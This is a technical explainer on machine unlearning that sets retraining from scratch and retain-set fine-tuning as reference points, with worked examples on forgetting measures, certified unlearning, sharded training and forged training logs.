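# Retraining from scratch and fine-tuning on retained data as reference points for machine unlearning

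## Forget sets, retain sets and the models being compared

Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of some of the training data from a trained model. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, an introduction for general readers, describes the goal as a model that behaves like one trained on the same data minus the unwanted part. One sure way to get such a model is to retrain from scratch without that part. This can take a great deal of computation for a large model, so most research looks for ways to change the existing model with less. Researchers mostly test whether the change worked by comparing the result with other models. Two common reference points are a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data and the original model fine-tuned briefly on the remaining data.

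### Why deleting a file leaves its effect in place

A neural network computes its outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters. A small image classifier has about eleven million of them. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines training as searching for parameters that minimize the model's error on a fixed collection of examples. The parameters usually start at random values. A program draws a small batch of examples, measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers that error. It repeats this many thousands of times with new batches, and the finished model then runs without the examples.

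The finished parameters have no slot for a particular example. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, a report written for the European Data Protection Board, explains why. Each training step starts from the parameters that earlier steps left, so an example used only once affects every later step. The batches also come in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Shrishak therefore says that a request for erasure involves deleting both the personal data and its influence on the trained model. Deleting the file removes only the data. Liu compares training data to consumables, which can't be returned after use.

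Influence here means the difference that having trained on given examples makes to the model. For a single example there is a standard way to put a number on it, the memorisation score, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman:

memorisation score = (chance that a model trained on all the data gives the example its label) − (chance that a model trained on all the data except that example does so)

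Suppose someone labels a photograph of a cat "chair". Models trained on the photograph can learn the wrong label, while models trained without it will almost never predict "chair", so the score is close to 1. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat photograph among thousands of others, the score is close to 0 because both groups of models predict "cat", so removing the photograph from the training data barely changes the prediction.

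### The narrator's request

Suppose a company has trained a text-to-speech model on recordings by several thousand audiobook narrators, and one narrator withdraws their recordings. Those recordings are the forget set, the training examples whose effect on the model the company has to remove. All the other recordings are the retain set. The narrator presumably wants the model to stop speaking in their voice. This is the target behaviour, meaning what the person asking for removal wants the model to stop doing, whichever examples taught it.

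In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how a provider of models that can copy a voice from a three-second sample could honour the wishes of speakers who opt out. They tried to remove ten speakers, with about twenty minutes of audio each, from a model trained on 50,000 hours of English speech. This scenario resembles real disputes in Illinois, where journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators have sued Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Meta, alleging that the companies trained voice models on their voices without consent (OECD, *Tech Giants Sued for Using Voiceprints to Train AI Without Consent*, 2026). By August 2026, Google and Meta had asked federal judges to dismiss the suits against them (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026).

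Duplicates in a dataset can put the same item in both the forget set and the retain set. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) found that the 4,377 rows of MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, contain only 1,175 different questions. A random split therefore leaves about half of the forget questions in the retain set as well. The narrator's company would make the same mistake if its archive held an audiobook under two titles and it withdrew only one of them.

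Liu sorts the reasons people ask for removal into two groups. The first is access revocation, where people take back data that they own or that concerns them. Privacy law is the oldest motive of this kind. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, and *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) lists comparable laws in California, Canada and China. Copyright is another motive. The second group is model correction, where a developer finds that a model was trained on something bad and wants to repair it. Examples range from wrong labels to knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon.

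Someone who revokes access to data can usually identify it, but a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability often has only a sample of the examples that taught it, and cares little about those particular examples. Liu adds that revocation may require proof, while correction can do without formal guarantees because people readily deploy models they judge safe enough. The narrator names certain files, as in a revocation request, but wants to stop a behaviour, as in a correction request.

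### Four models

Most unlearning experiments compare some or all of the following models.

| Model | How developers make it | In the narrator's case |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Train on the forget set and the retain set together | The model now in service |
| Retrained | Start again from random parameters and train on the retain set alone, by the same recipe | A new model that has never had the narrator's recordings |
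| Fine-tuned on the retain set | Take the original model and train it further on the retain set, with no use of the forget set | The model now in service, after some more training on the other narrators |
| Unlearned by another method | Change the original model in some way designed to remove the forget set's effect | The model now in service, after, for example, training that raises its error on the narrator's recordings |

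Retraining is the simplest form of exact unlearning, meaning any procedure whose result has the same distribution as retraining without the forget set. The other two ways of changing the original model count as approximate unlearning, which tries to approximate a retrained model with less computation. In image-classification experiments by Jia, Liu and colleagues (*Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, 2023), fine-tuning on the retain set took about 6% of the running time of retraining. The hope is that the model will lose what it learned from the forget set on its own while it trains on other data, as networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones.

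A comparison model can serve as a reference model, which a successful method should resemble, or as a baseline, a simple method that a new one should beat. Resembling the reference is good whether the scores are high or low. A new method that does no better than its baseline does not justify its extra complexity. Khan and colleagues use the terms this way, with a model trained only on the retain set as their reference and the unchanged original model as their "do-nothing baseline".

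Other papers use these labels differently. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) lists retain-set fine-tuning among the baselines and reports the original and retrained models "for reference". *Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) calls all three "reference methods", but treats only the retrained model as the gold standard. Kim and colleagues list retraining as a baseline, next to fine-tuning. This is reasonable because they are testing whether a voice has been removed, and retraining is one more way of trying to remove it that may not work.

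Researchers also disagree about how far to trust a retrained model as a reference point. *RULER* (2026), which proposes checking unlearning inside the model as well as at its outputs, calls the retrained model an "oracle" with no knowledge of the forget set. Khan and colleagues reject that name because the retain set may contain information related to the forget set, the result depends on one training recipe, and the same data could produce other valid models. *Position* (2026), which argues that language model researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely, still calls for testing every claim of unlearning against an explicit retraining reference or a clearly stated substitute.

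### The common measures

Accuracy is the share of examples a model gets right, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes accuracy-based measures as the most widely used. Researchers compute accuracy on the forget set, the retain set, and test data that none of the models trained on. Retain-set and test accuracy show whether the model still performs well. Forget-set accuracy is meant to show whether the removal worked, but it is easy to misread.

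Mirlach and colleagues provide a convenient set of figures. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of little photographs in ten classes, and picked 1% of the training pool at random as the forget set, roughly 450 photographs. These are their averages over three runs for the original and retrained models, with unlearning accuracy worked out from the forget-set accuracy:

| Measure | Original model | Retrained model |
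|---|---|---|
| Retain-set accuracy | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Test accuracy | 94.20% | 94.34% |
| Forget-set accuracy | 100.00% | 94.22% |
| Unlearning accuracy | 0.00% | 5.78% |
| Membership inference attack (AUC) | 60.11% | 49.98% |

The retrained model classifies 94% of the forget set correctly, almost exactly its score on the test data, because it was trained on neither set. It learned what cats and lorries look like from the retained photographs, and it misclassifies about 26 of the 450 images in the forget set.

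Jia and colleagues define unlearning accuracy as 100% minus forget-set accuracy. A good value is one close to the retrained model's, and they warn against assuming that higher is better. In the example above, a method that pushed forget-set accuracy down to 40% would have an unlearning accuracy of 60% and would be much further from the retrained model than the original model is. The right value depends on the forget set. Where the tests in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* remove whole classes, the model trained only on retained data scores 0% on them, as expected of a classifier that has never had an example with that label, so a very low forget-set accuracy is the right result. Readers should also check the definition in each paper, since Shrishak uses "unlearning accuracy" to mean forget-set accuracy itself.

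Matching the reference's accuracy on the forget set is only limited evidence of unlearning. Khan and colleagues say that this accuracy reflects whether a model suppresses answers and does not show that the information is gone. *Position* similarly criticizes many language-model benchmarks for rewarding a model that does not disclose something when asked, which developers can achieve without removing any of the data's influence.

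The last row of the table comes from a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data. The version that Mirlach and colleagues used divides the probability the model gives to an example's true label by the average probability that four models trained without the forget set give to the same label. A high ratio suggests that the model was trained on the example. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes the attack's success over many examples. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen forget example has a higher ratio than a randomly chosen example from outside the training data. An AUC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is no better than guessing.

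The meaning of an AUC after unlearning depends on the AUC of the original model. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached 60% against a model that had certainly trained on the forget set. The same researchers got almost 88% with a larger model and a harder collection of photographs in 200 classes. A result of 55% after unlearning would be a modest change in the first case and a very large one in the second. Shrishak considers the test unreliable because a well-built model may resist the attack even before unlearning, in which case a score near 50% is no evidence that unlearning worked. Scores can also fall below 50%. AMUN, one of the methods that Mirlach and colleagues compared, lowered the AUC on CIFAR-10 to 44%, which means that the forget examples looked less like training data than photographs the model had never seen, and an attacker could use that difference too.

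Some papers report the attack on another scale. The "MIA-Efficacy" of Jia and colleagues is the share of the forget set that the attacker classifies as examples the model did not train on. Higher values suggest that less information remains, and 50% has no special meaning. Li and colleagues tested 23 methods in six scenarios and concluded that no single measure captures effectiveness, efficiency and preserved performance together.

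None of these measures quite fits the narrator's case. A speech model has no list of classes to choose from, so Kim and colleagues used a separate speaker-recognition model to score how closely the generated speech resembled the voice in the sample, and they counted wrongly spoken words to check that the speech was still usable. A membership inference attack on the narrator's recordings would test whether they can be detected as training data, not whether the model can still imitate the voice. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that an attacker may fail to recognise any example in the forget set while the model keeps the behaviour those examples represent. The company could then correctly show that its model has no detectable trace of the narrator's files, while the model could still read novels aloud in the narrator's voice.

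Retraining from scratch would not necessarily stop the imitation either, because the model can still learn how to copy a voice from thousands of other narrators. Kim and colleagues found that neither retraining nor fine-tuning stopped it. It is therefore worth checking whether either model lacks the target behaviour before using it to judge an unlearning method.

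## How retraining from scratch serves as the standard

### Where the idea came from

Researchers first described retraining as the obvious but slow way to remove data, and a few years later began to define successful unlearning by it. Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, coined the term "machine unlearning" and called retraining the naive approach. One of their examples was Zozzle, which detects malicious JavaScript. If an attacker slips misleading samples into its training data, it stays unreliable until somebody removes them. Retraining Zozzle took more than a day, while Cao and Yang's method took under a second.

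The shortcut works because Zozzle's classifier depends on its data only through counts, such as how many malicious samples contain a certain feature. Subtracting one sample from the counts produces exactly the model that retraining would. Neural networks have no such counts. For algorithms that learn step by step, Cao and Yang proposed subtracting the sample's contribution to the finished model and then resuming training on the remaining data, which is close to retain-set fine-tuning. They measured success by "completeness", the share of test inputs on which the unlearned and retrained systems give the same answer, whether or not it is correct. Random choices in training can lead to different models, so they required only that the unlearned system match one of the models that retraining could have produced.

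*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an email from UK Biobank, a medical database of half a million people, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn. The paper defines deletion as producing the same distribution of models as training without the deleted example. Any learning algorithm can meet this definition by retraining on the remaining data, so the paper treats deletion purely as a problem of how much computation it takes. It also separates deletion from privacy, noting that a system that published its entire dataset could still support deletion in this sense. The paper's fast method for k-means clustering, which groups data around average points, rounds the averages to a grid so that removing one example rarely changes them, and retrains only when the removal would change them.

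In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) applied an equivalent definition to deep neural networks. They called retraining the most convincing way to show that a person's data has been removed, and then looked for a way to do it with less computation.

### What retraining involves

When developers retrain, they keep the architecture and the training settings, including the number of passes over the data, so a training set that is 1% smaller means about 1% fewer updates. They also have to redo any earlier step that used the forget set. For example, Zozzle first selects the features that best separate malicious programs from harmless ones, so Cao and Yang updated that selection as well as the classifier.

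The retrained model depends only on the retain set, the recipe, the random starting values and the random order of the batches, none of which depends on the forget set. If the narrator had recorded different books, the company would still get the same retrained model from the same random numbers. So the data covered by the request cannot influence the retrained model, provided that the forget set lists all of it. This argument does not apply to fine-tuning, which starts from the original model's parameters, which the narrator's recordings helped to set.

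The guarantee covers influence and not ability, so a retrained model can still get many forget examples right, as on CIFAR-10.

Retraining is expensive because a provider that retrains for every deletion request pays for a full training run each time. The provider can save up requests and retrain once for all of them, but the old model stays in service while people wait. *Position* describes exact unlearning as rarely attainable for large models. Researchers who use retraining only as a reference also face this cost, and they often need more than one retrained model.

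### A distribution of models

Two training runs on the same data end with different parameters partly because the batches come in a random order. The starting values are random too, and Bourtoule and colleagues add that processors working in parallel may finish their work in a different order each time. A network's loss also has many low points, and small early differences can lead two runs to different ones. Even networks that behave identically can have different parameters, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes no output. In *Machine Unlearning*, a set of slides on a 2023 unlearning competition, Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues therefore warn that the gold standard "is not a single model".

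The retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier misclassified about 26 of some 450 forget images on average. Another retrained model might misclassify 22 or 30, or a different set of 26. An unlearned model that disagrees with one retrained model on a few images may therefore be no further from it than a second retrained model would be. Researchers can judge the gap only if they know how much retrained models differ from each other.

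### Exact unlearning and the (ε, δ) relaxation

Write D for the training data, S for the forget set, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every D and S:

U(A(D), S, D) has the same distribution as A(D without S)

In other words, any set of models is as likely to contain the result of unlearning as the result of retraining.

This definition is stricter than Cao and Yang's. Suppose retraining would produce model X half the time and model Y half the time, whichever of two narrators withdrew. A procedure that always returned X when the first narrator withdrew and Y when the second did would pass Cao and Yang's test, since retraining could have produced either model. But anyone who knew the procedure could tell from the model which narrator had withdrawn. The procedure fails the stricter definition because it doesn't return X and Y equally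 often for each narrator.

Most practical methods cannot achieve equality, so researchers allow a limited difference. A procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set of models R:

Pr[A(D without S) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) is in R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without S) is in R] + δ

Pr is the probability over the random choices in training and unlearning, and e is about 2.718. R is a set of models, such as all those that misread a particular sentence. ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows a small additional difference between them. Setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning.

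Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. Then e^ε is about 1.105. If retraining produces a model in R 20% of the time, unlearning must do so between 18.1% and 22.1% of the time. Another way to read ε is to imagine an auditor who receives one model, which is equally likely to come from retraining or from unlearning, and has to guess which. With δ = 0, ε limits how often even the best auditor can be right:

| ε | Largest ratio of probabilities | Best possible rate of correct guesses |
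|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |

The allowance δ must be very small for the guarantee to be useful. For example, a procedure that retrains from scratch 99% of the time and returns the original model unchanged the other 1% satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01.

The relaxation comes from differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single example can change the distribution of models. A model trained this way already meets the matching definition of unlearning for a single example, so the provider could respond to a withdrawal by doing nothing. Bourtoule and colleagues rejected this because the example keeps a small influence, and because a limit of zero would prevent the model from learning anything from its data.

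Researchers call a method certified if it comes with a proof that it meets the (ε, δ) definition. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) reports that most such proofs need a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks do not have. Only a handful of recent methods have proofs that cover neural networks. The paper's definition requires closeness to some procedure that uses only the retain set, but that procedure need not be the developer's ordinary training recipe.

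### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues kept unlearning exact but reduced the computation it requires by changing how developers initially train the model. In their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), developers randomly split the data into shards and train a separate model on each, without passing information between models. The system combines the models' predictions by majority vote or averaging. When somebody withdraws an example, developers retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

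Suppose the narrator's company has 100,000 recordings in 10 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues found that training time grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the number of recordings that the company must train on again is a fair measure of cost. Their formulas give these expected costs:

| Request | Full retraining | SISA with 10 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 recording | 99,999 | 9,999 |
| 10 recordings, one after another | about 1,000,000 | about 100,000 |
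| 10 recordings, all at once | 99,990 | about 65,000 |
| 30 recordings, all at once | 99,970 | about 96,000 |

Large batches of requests reduce the saving because they affect more shards. The chance that a given shard contains none of ten random recordings is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%, so on average the company must retrain six or seven of its ten models. A narrator with 200 recordings scattered at random would almost certainly have some in every shard, so SISA would save nothing. The company would do better to keep all of a narrator's recordings in one shard.

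Slicing speeds up retraining further. Developers train each shard's model in stages and save its parameters before adding each new slice of data, so they can restart from the last save made before the withdrawn example was added. For a single request, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average, and it takes extra storage.

SISA reduces accuracy because each model learns from less data. When Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on two simple tasks. SISA handled 8 requests 4.6 times faster than full retraining on the first task, predicting from purchase records, and 18 requests 2.5 times faster on the second, reading house numbers. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the same arrangement leaves each model about 64 photographs per class. Retraining was only 1.36 times faster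 for 39 requests, and top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses, fell by more than 19 points.

Starting from a model already trained on ImageNet greatly reduced the loss in accuracy. With CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, split into 10 shards, the loss was about 4 points in ordinary accuracy and under 1 point in top-5 accuracy. But retraining a shard doesn't remove anything the starting model learned from ImageNet.

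SISA is exact relative to sharded training, and a company that trained one large model in the usual way cannot apply it afterwards. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves SISA's guarantee on the condition that deletion requests do not depend on the published models. Narrators who withdraw because they heard the model imitate them would break this condition. Nine of the ten models might be kept, but they would no longer have the same distribution as freshly trained models, because their outputs influenced who left.

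### Why the parameters cannot settle the question

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an outsider cannot check a claim of unlearning by looking at the finished model, because training can reach the same parameters with and without the data in question.

Thudi and colleagues' argument starts from a single training step. The step depends only on the average of the updates computed from the examples in the batch, so two different batches with nearly the same average move the parameters to nearly the same place. A company that wants to keep its model can find every batch in its training log that included the narrator's recordings. For each one, it searches for a batch without them that produces almost the same step, and writes that batch into the log instead. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The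 model has not changed, but the log is now a plausible record of a training run that never used the recordings.

Large batches make forging easier. If the updates for single examples have variance σ², the average over a batch of b examples has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this average is more than t from the overall mean is at most σ²/(b·t²). With σ² = 1 and t = 0.1, that limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two batch averages that are both within t of the mean are within 2t of each other, so one batch can replace the other if the auditor tolerates an error of that size. Auditors have to tolerate some error because the same computation gives slightly different results on different hardware.

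Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They drew random batches without the target example and kept the batch whose training step came closest to the real step. With batches of 1,000, the parameters after the forged step were about a millionth away from the true ones. They concluded that developers can define unlearning only by the procedure they follow, and that an auditor can check only whether the developers followed it. This applies to retraining too, since a company could forge the log of a retraining run that never took place.

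The argument is convincing against anyone who judges exactness by the parameters alone, or who measures unlearning by the distance to one retrained model. It is less convincing against the definition based on distributions. A forger needs the narrator's recordings to pick batches that imitate the narrator's. Honest retraining draws its batches at random, so it could in principle arrive at the same parameters but is extremely unlikely to. Thudi and colleagues answer that a forger could also rig the sampling so that the probabilities match, but the forger would then no longer be following the original training recipe.

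Later papers disagree about how serious forging is in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing attacks cannot forge a step with zero error. A verifier with the original hardware and software could therefore catch them, but the paper describes always requiring such a strict check as unrealistic. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, show that the substitutes for a given data point become vanishingly rare as the tolerance shrinks. Under their assumptions, the volume of substitutes falls at least as fast as the tolerance raised to the power (d − r)/2, where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times smaller cuts the upper limit on that volume by a factor of ten billion. They infer that forgers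 would need unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. The result describes how quickly substitutes disappear, but an auditor also needs to know how many remain at the tolerance that real hardware requires.

Thudi and colleagues suggested verifiable computation, in which a company proves which data it used in each calculation. They warned that this would not be enough on its own, because a company could run the calculation correctly on forged batches. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this idea using zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that a computation took place without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known forging attacks.

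### Comparing behaviour statistically

Researchers can also test the distributions of models' outputs instead of their parameters. Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues describe an approach in which an auditor receives either a retrained or an unlearned model and guesses which it is, about a thousand times. To save effort, the competition's organizers compared the distributions of a single output number for each forget example. They tried many attacks and kept the most successful. About 40% of leaderboard entries beat the baseline of a few passes of fine-tuning on the retain set.

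*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) objects that definitions based on retraining generally cannot be audited because the retrained reference model is unknown. It instead tests the model's outputs for statistical independence, and proves that a model that passes this test and remains useful achieves approximate unlearning in the usual sense.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues avoid needing a retrained model in a different way. If unlearning works, two models that have unlearned different forget sets should both resemble a model trained on the retain set alone, and therefore each other. In their main test, they set aside 4,500 CIFAR-100 images. For each run, they trained a model on the retain set plus a random half of these images, then applied the unlearning method to that half. For 3,000 of the 4,500 images, an auditor used the resulting model to guess whether each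 had been in training. The number of correct guesses gives a lower limit on ε with 95% confidence, and more correct guesses give a higher limit.

The limit was about 0 for a certified method that adds noise during unlearning and 81.5 for retain-set fine-tuning. Taken literally, 81.5 means some outcome is at least 10^35 times more likely under one procedure than under the other. The figure is so high partly because the test combines weak evidence about each of 3,000 images, but it is still strong evidence that fine-tuning leaves traces of the forget set. A limit near 0 is much weaker evidence of success, because it may only mean that the auditor's attack was too weak. The certified method scored about 0 even when the researchers relaxed its guarantee to ε = 100,000, which is practically no guarantee.

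These tests answer part of the objection from Thudi and colleagues, since they can show without relying on the parameters that a method fails. But they require running the training and unlearning procedures many times. For the CIFAR-100 test, Sarmasarkar and colleagues needed 50 runs to calibrate the auditor and 10 more to score it. A narrator who can only listen to the company's one finished model can't do this, and would have to rely on an auditor with access to the whole procedure.

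## Why training further on the retained data changes so little

Fine-tuning on the retain set continues the original model's training without the examples to be forgotten. Each step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss on a batch of retained examples. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The forget set is not used in this calculation. Two versions of the company's speech model that do equally well on the other narrators have the same retain-set loss, even if only one of them can still imitate the narrator who withdrew.

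Fine-tuning changes parameters only where that lowers the loss on the retained data, which the original training has already lowered. Many networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit their training data in many different ways. Developers often train such networks until they fit every example exactly, a state known as interpolation. The loss is then at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning leaves the parameters unchanged. This is also true when batches are drawn at random, because the gradient is zero for each example separately.

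### A model with two weights

Take a model that multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results. The retain set is a single example, x = (1, 1) with label y = 2. The forget set is x = (0, 1) with y = 3. To fit both, the weights must satisfy:

w₁ + w₂ = 2

w₂ = 3

The original model therefore has weights (−1, 3). If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient on an example is (prediction − label) × x.

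Fine-tuning starts with the weights at (−1, 3). The prediction for the retain example is −1 + 3 = 2, which is correct, so the gradient is (0, 0). The weights stay at (−1, 3) after any number of steps, so the model still predicts 3 for the forget example.

Retraining starts with the weights at (0, 0). The prediction for the retain example is 0, the error is −2, and the gradient is (−2, −2). With a step size of 0.1, the first three steps move the weights to (0.2, 0.2), (0.36, 0.36) and (0.488, 0.488). The weights eventually settle at (1, 1).

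| Model | Weights | Prediction for the retain example (label 2) | Prediction for the forget example (label 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−1, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | (−1, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| Retrained | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the retain example, and the starting point determines which pair training reaches. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 1), so both weights change by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. The gap is 4 in the original model and 0 in a model that starts from zero. Subtracting the retrained weights from the original ones gives (−2, 2), which is left over from the forget example. It adds −2 + 2 = 0 to the retain prediction but 2 to the forget prediction.

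Real networks start from small random values, and these affect the final weights too. Retraining from (0.1, −0.1) would end at (1.1, 0.9). This effect doesn't depend on the forget example, so it carries no information about that example.

Training also tends to stop slightly short of an exact fit. If the original weights are (−0.9, 2.94), the retain prediction is 2.04. Fine-tuning corrects it by lowering both weights by 0.02, so the forget prediction falls from 2.94 to 2.92. If the original weights are (−0.9, 2.8), the retain prediction is 1.9. Fine-tuning then raises both weights by 0.05, and the forget prediction rises from 2.8 to 2.85, closer to the label the model is meant to forget. In both cases the forget prediction changes by only half the original error on the retain example.

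### How slowly weight decay works

Developers usually add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step:

new weights = (1 − step size × λ) × old weights − step size × gradient

Training on the retain example quickly corrects any change that affects its prediction, but does not counteract the shrinking of the leftover part. With λ = 0.0005 and a step size of 0.1, the leftover is multiplied by 1 − 0.00005 at each step, so it takes about 13,900 steps to halve (ln 2 / 0.00005). By then the weights are close to (0, 2) and the model predicts about 2 for the forget example. Removing 99% of the leftover takes about 92,000 steps.

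Fine-tuning runs are much shorter. In *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned image classifiers for ten passes over the data at a step size of 0.01. Removing one class from CIFAR-10 leaves 45,000 photographs, so ten passes in batches of 128 would take about 3,500 steps. Over that many steps at this smaller step size, the same weight decay would remove less than 2% of the leftover. Momentum, a common addition that carries part of each step into the next, can speed this up about tenfold, but more than 80% of the leftover would still remain.

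### What the theorems prove

Ding and colleagues proved that the two-weight result holds for linear models with more weights than training examples, assuming that some set of weights gives every label exactly. The original model has the smallest-norm weights that fit all the data, and the retrained model has the smallest-norm weights that fit the retain set. The fine-tuned model has the weights closest to the original model's that fit the fine-tuning data, which may be only part of the retain set.

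| | Fine-tuned model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1: the forget and retain sets use separate input features | Zero loss on both sets | Zero loss on the retain set; on the forget set, the average squared label |
| Theorem 2: they share some features | Zero loss on both sets | Zero loss on the retain set; on the forget set, the average squared gap between the labels and what the retained data alone leads the model to predict |

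When the forget and retained examples use separate features, the retrained model predicts 0 for every forget example because its weights on those examples' features stay at zero. The two-weight model has shared features, since both examples use the second input. When retrained from scratch, it has a squared error of (1 − 3)² = 4 on the forget example.

The proofs use a projection formula that splits the fine-tuned weights into two parts. The first has no effect on the fine-tuning examples, so fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. The second is determined by those examples and was already correct in the original model, so adding the two parts gives back the original weights. In the example, the parts are (−2, 2) and (1, 1), which add up to (−1, 3). Ding and colleagues also ran a simulation with 30 retained and 10 forget examples, and the forget loss stayed at zero whether they fine-tuned on 1 retained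 example or 29.

These theorems follow almost directly from the assumption of an exact fit, because if a model already fits the data perfectly, the closest perfect fit is the model itself. They explain the mechanism well, but how far they apply to a real network depends on how closely it fits its data.

*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) extends the argument beyond linear models. Theorem 2.1 covers any update that starts from the original parameters and adds some combination of the retain-set loss gradient, the forget-set loss gradient and random noise that averages to zero. If the original model fits every example exactly, both gradients are zero and the update only adds noise. This applies even to gradient ascent, which is meant to raise the loss on the forget set. But the theorem covers only a single update computed at the original model.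 Once noise or an imperfect fit has moved the parameters, later gradients may not be zero.

By the same argument, the original model already has the lowest possible retain-set loss, so low loss alone cannot define successful unlearning. Block and colleagues therefore define the target as the simplest model that fits the retain set, measuring simplicity by, for example, the overall size of the parameters. In the two-weight case, the smallest pair of weights that add up to 2 is (1, 1), so their target is the retrained model. For deep networks, their definition can give a different model from the usual one, because ordinary retraining does not necessarily find the simplest fit.

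Their definition also suggests a method, which shrinks the parameters rather than following the loss gradient. It moves them only in directions that, at least for small changes, don't affect the model's outputs on the retain set. From (−1, 3), the only such direction is (1, −1), which leads to (1, 1). Block and colleagues prove that this method gives the exact answer for all linear models.

### When there is only one minimum

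Fine-tuning works much better when the retained data determines a single best set of weights. Suppose we add another retained example, x = (1, 0) with y = 1, to the two-weight model's training data. No weights fit all three examples, so the original model's weights are a compromise, (1/3, 7/3), which predicts 2.33 for the forget example. Without the forget example, the only best fit is (1, 1). The retain-set gradient at the original weights is no longer zero, and fine-tuning with a step size of 0.1 at least halves the distance to (1, 1) every 36 steps.

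A loss is strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. It then has a single minimum, which gradient descent with suitably small steps reaches from any starting point, including the original model. Fine-tuning and retraining therefore converge to the same solution, and fine-tuning often starts closer to it. *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove an unlearning guarantee. Its procedure fine-tunes the original model on the retained data until it is provably close to the minimum, then adds enough random noise to hide the small remaining difference. The proof needs only a unique minimum, so it also covers some problems that are not convex.

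How long further training takes to unlearn the forget examples depends on how far apart the old and new minima are. If the forget examples resemble the rest of the data, the minima are close and little training is needed. If they are very different, unlearning even one of them this way can take longer than retraining from scratch.

Even when the loss has a unique minimum, fine-tuning may take too long to reach it in practice. Weight decay gives the original two-example problem a single minimum, very near (1, 1), but the loss curves so gently in the leftover direction that fine-tuning takes tens of thousands of steps to get there. The speed of forgetting depends on how strongly the retained data, or a penalty such as weight decay, pushes in the direction that separates the original model from the retrained one.

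### Adding noise with a guarantee

Adding noise during fine-tuning can hide the forget set's remaining influence before training has removed it. To see why, compare two runs of the same noisy fine-tuning, one starting from the original model and the other from a model trained without the forget set. If each step brings the runs closer together and fresh noise blurs the remaining difference, an observer eventually cannot tell which run produced the final parameters. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea for differential privacy. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) applied it to unlearning, but relied on strong convexity to bring the runs together.

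Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, removed that requirement. One version of their method first limits the overall size of the original parameters to C₀. At every step it limits the size of the retain-set gradient to C₁, applies weight decay and adds noise. With step size γ and T steps, the result satisfies the (ε, δ) definition if the noise has variance:

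σ² = (72γλ log(1/δ) / ε²) × (C₀(1 − γλ)^T + C₁/λ)²

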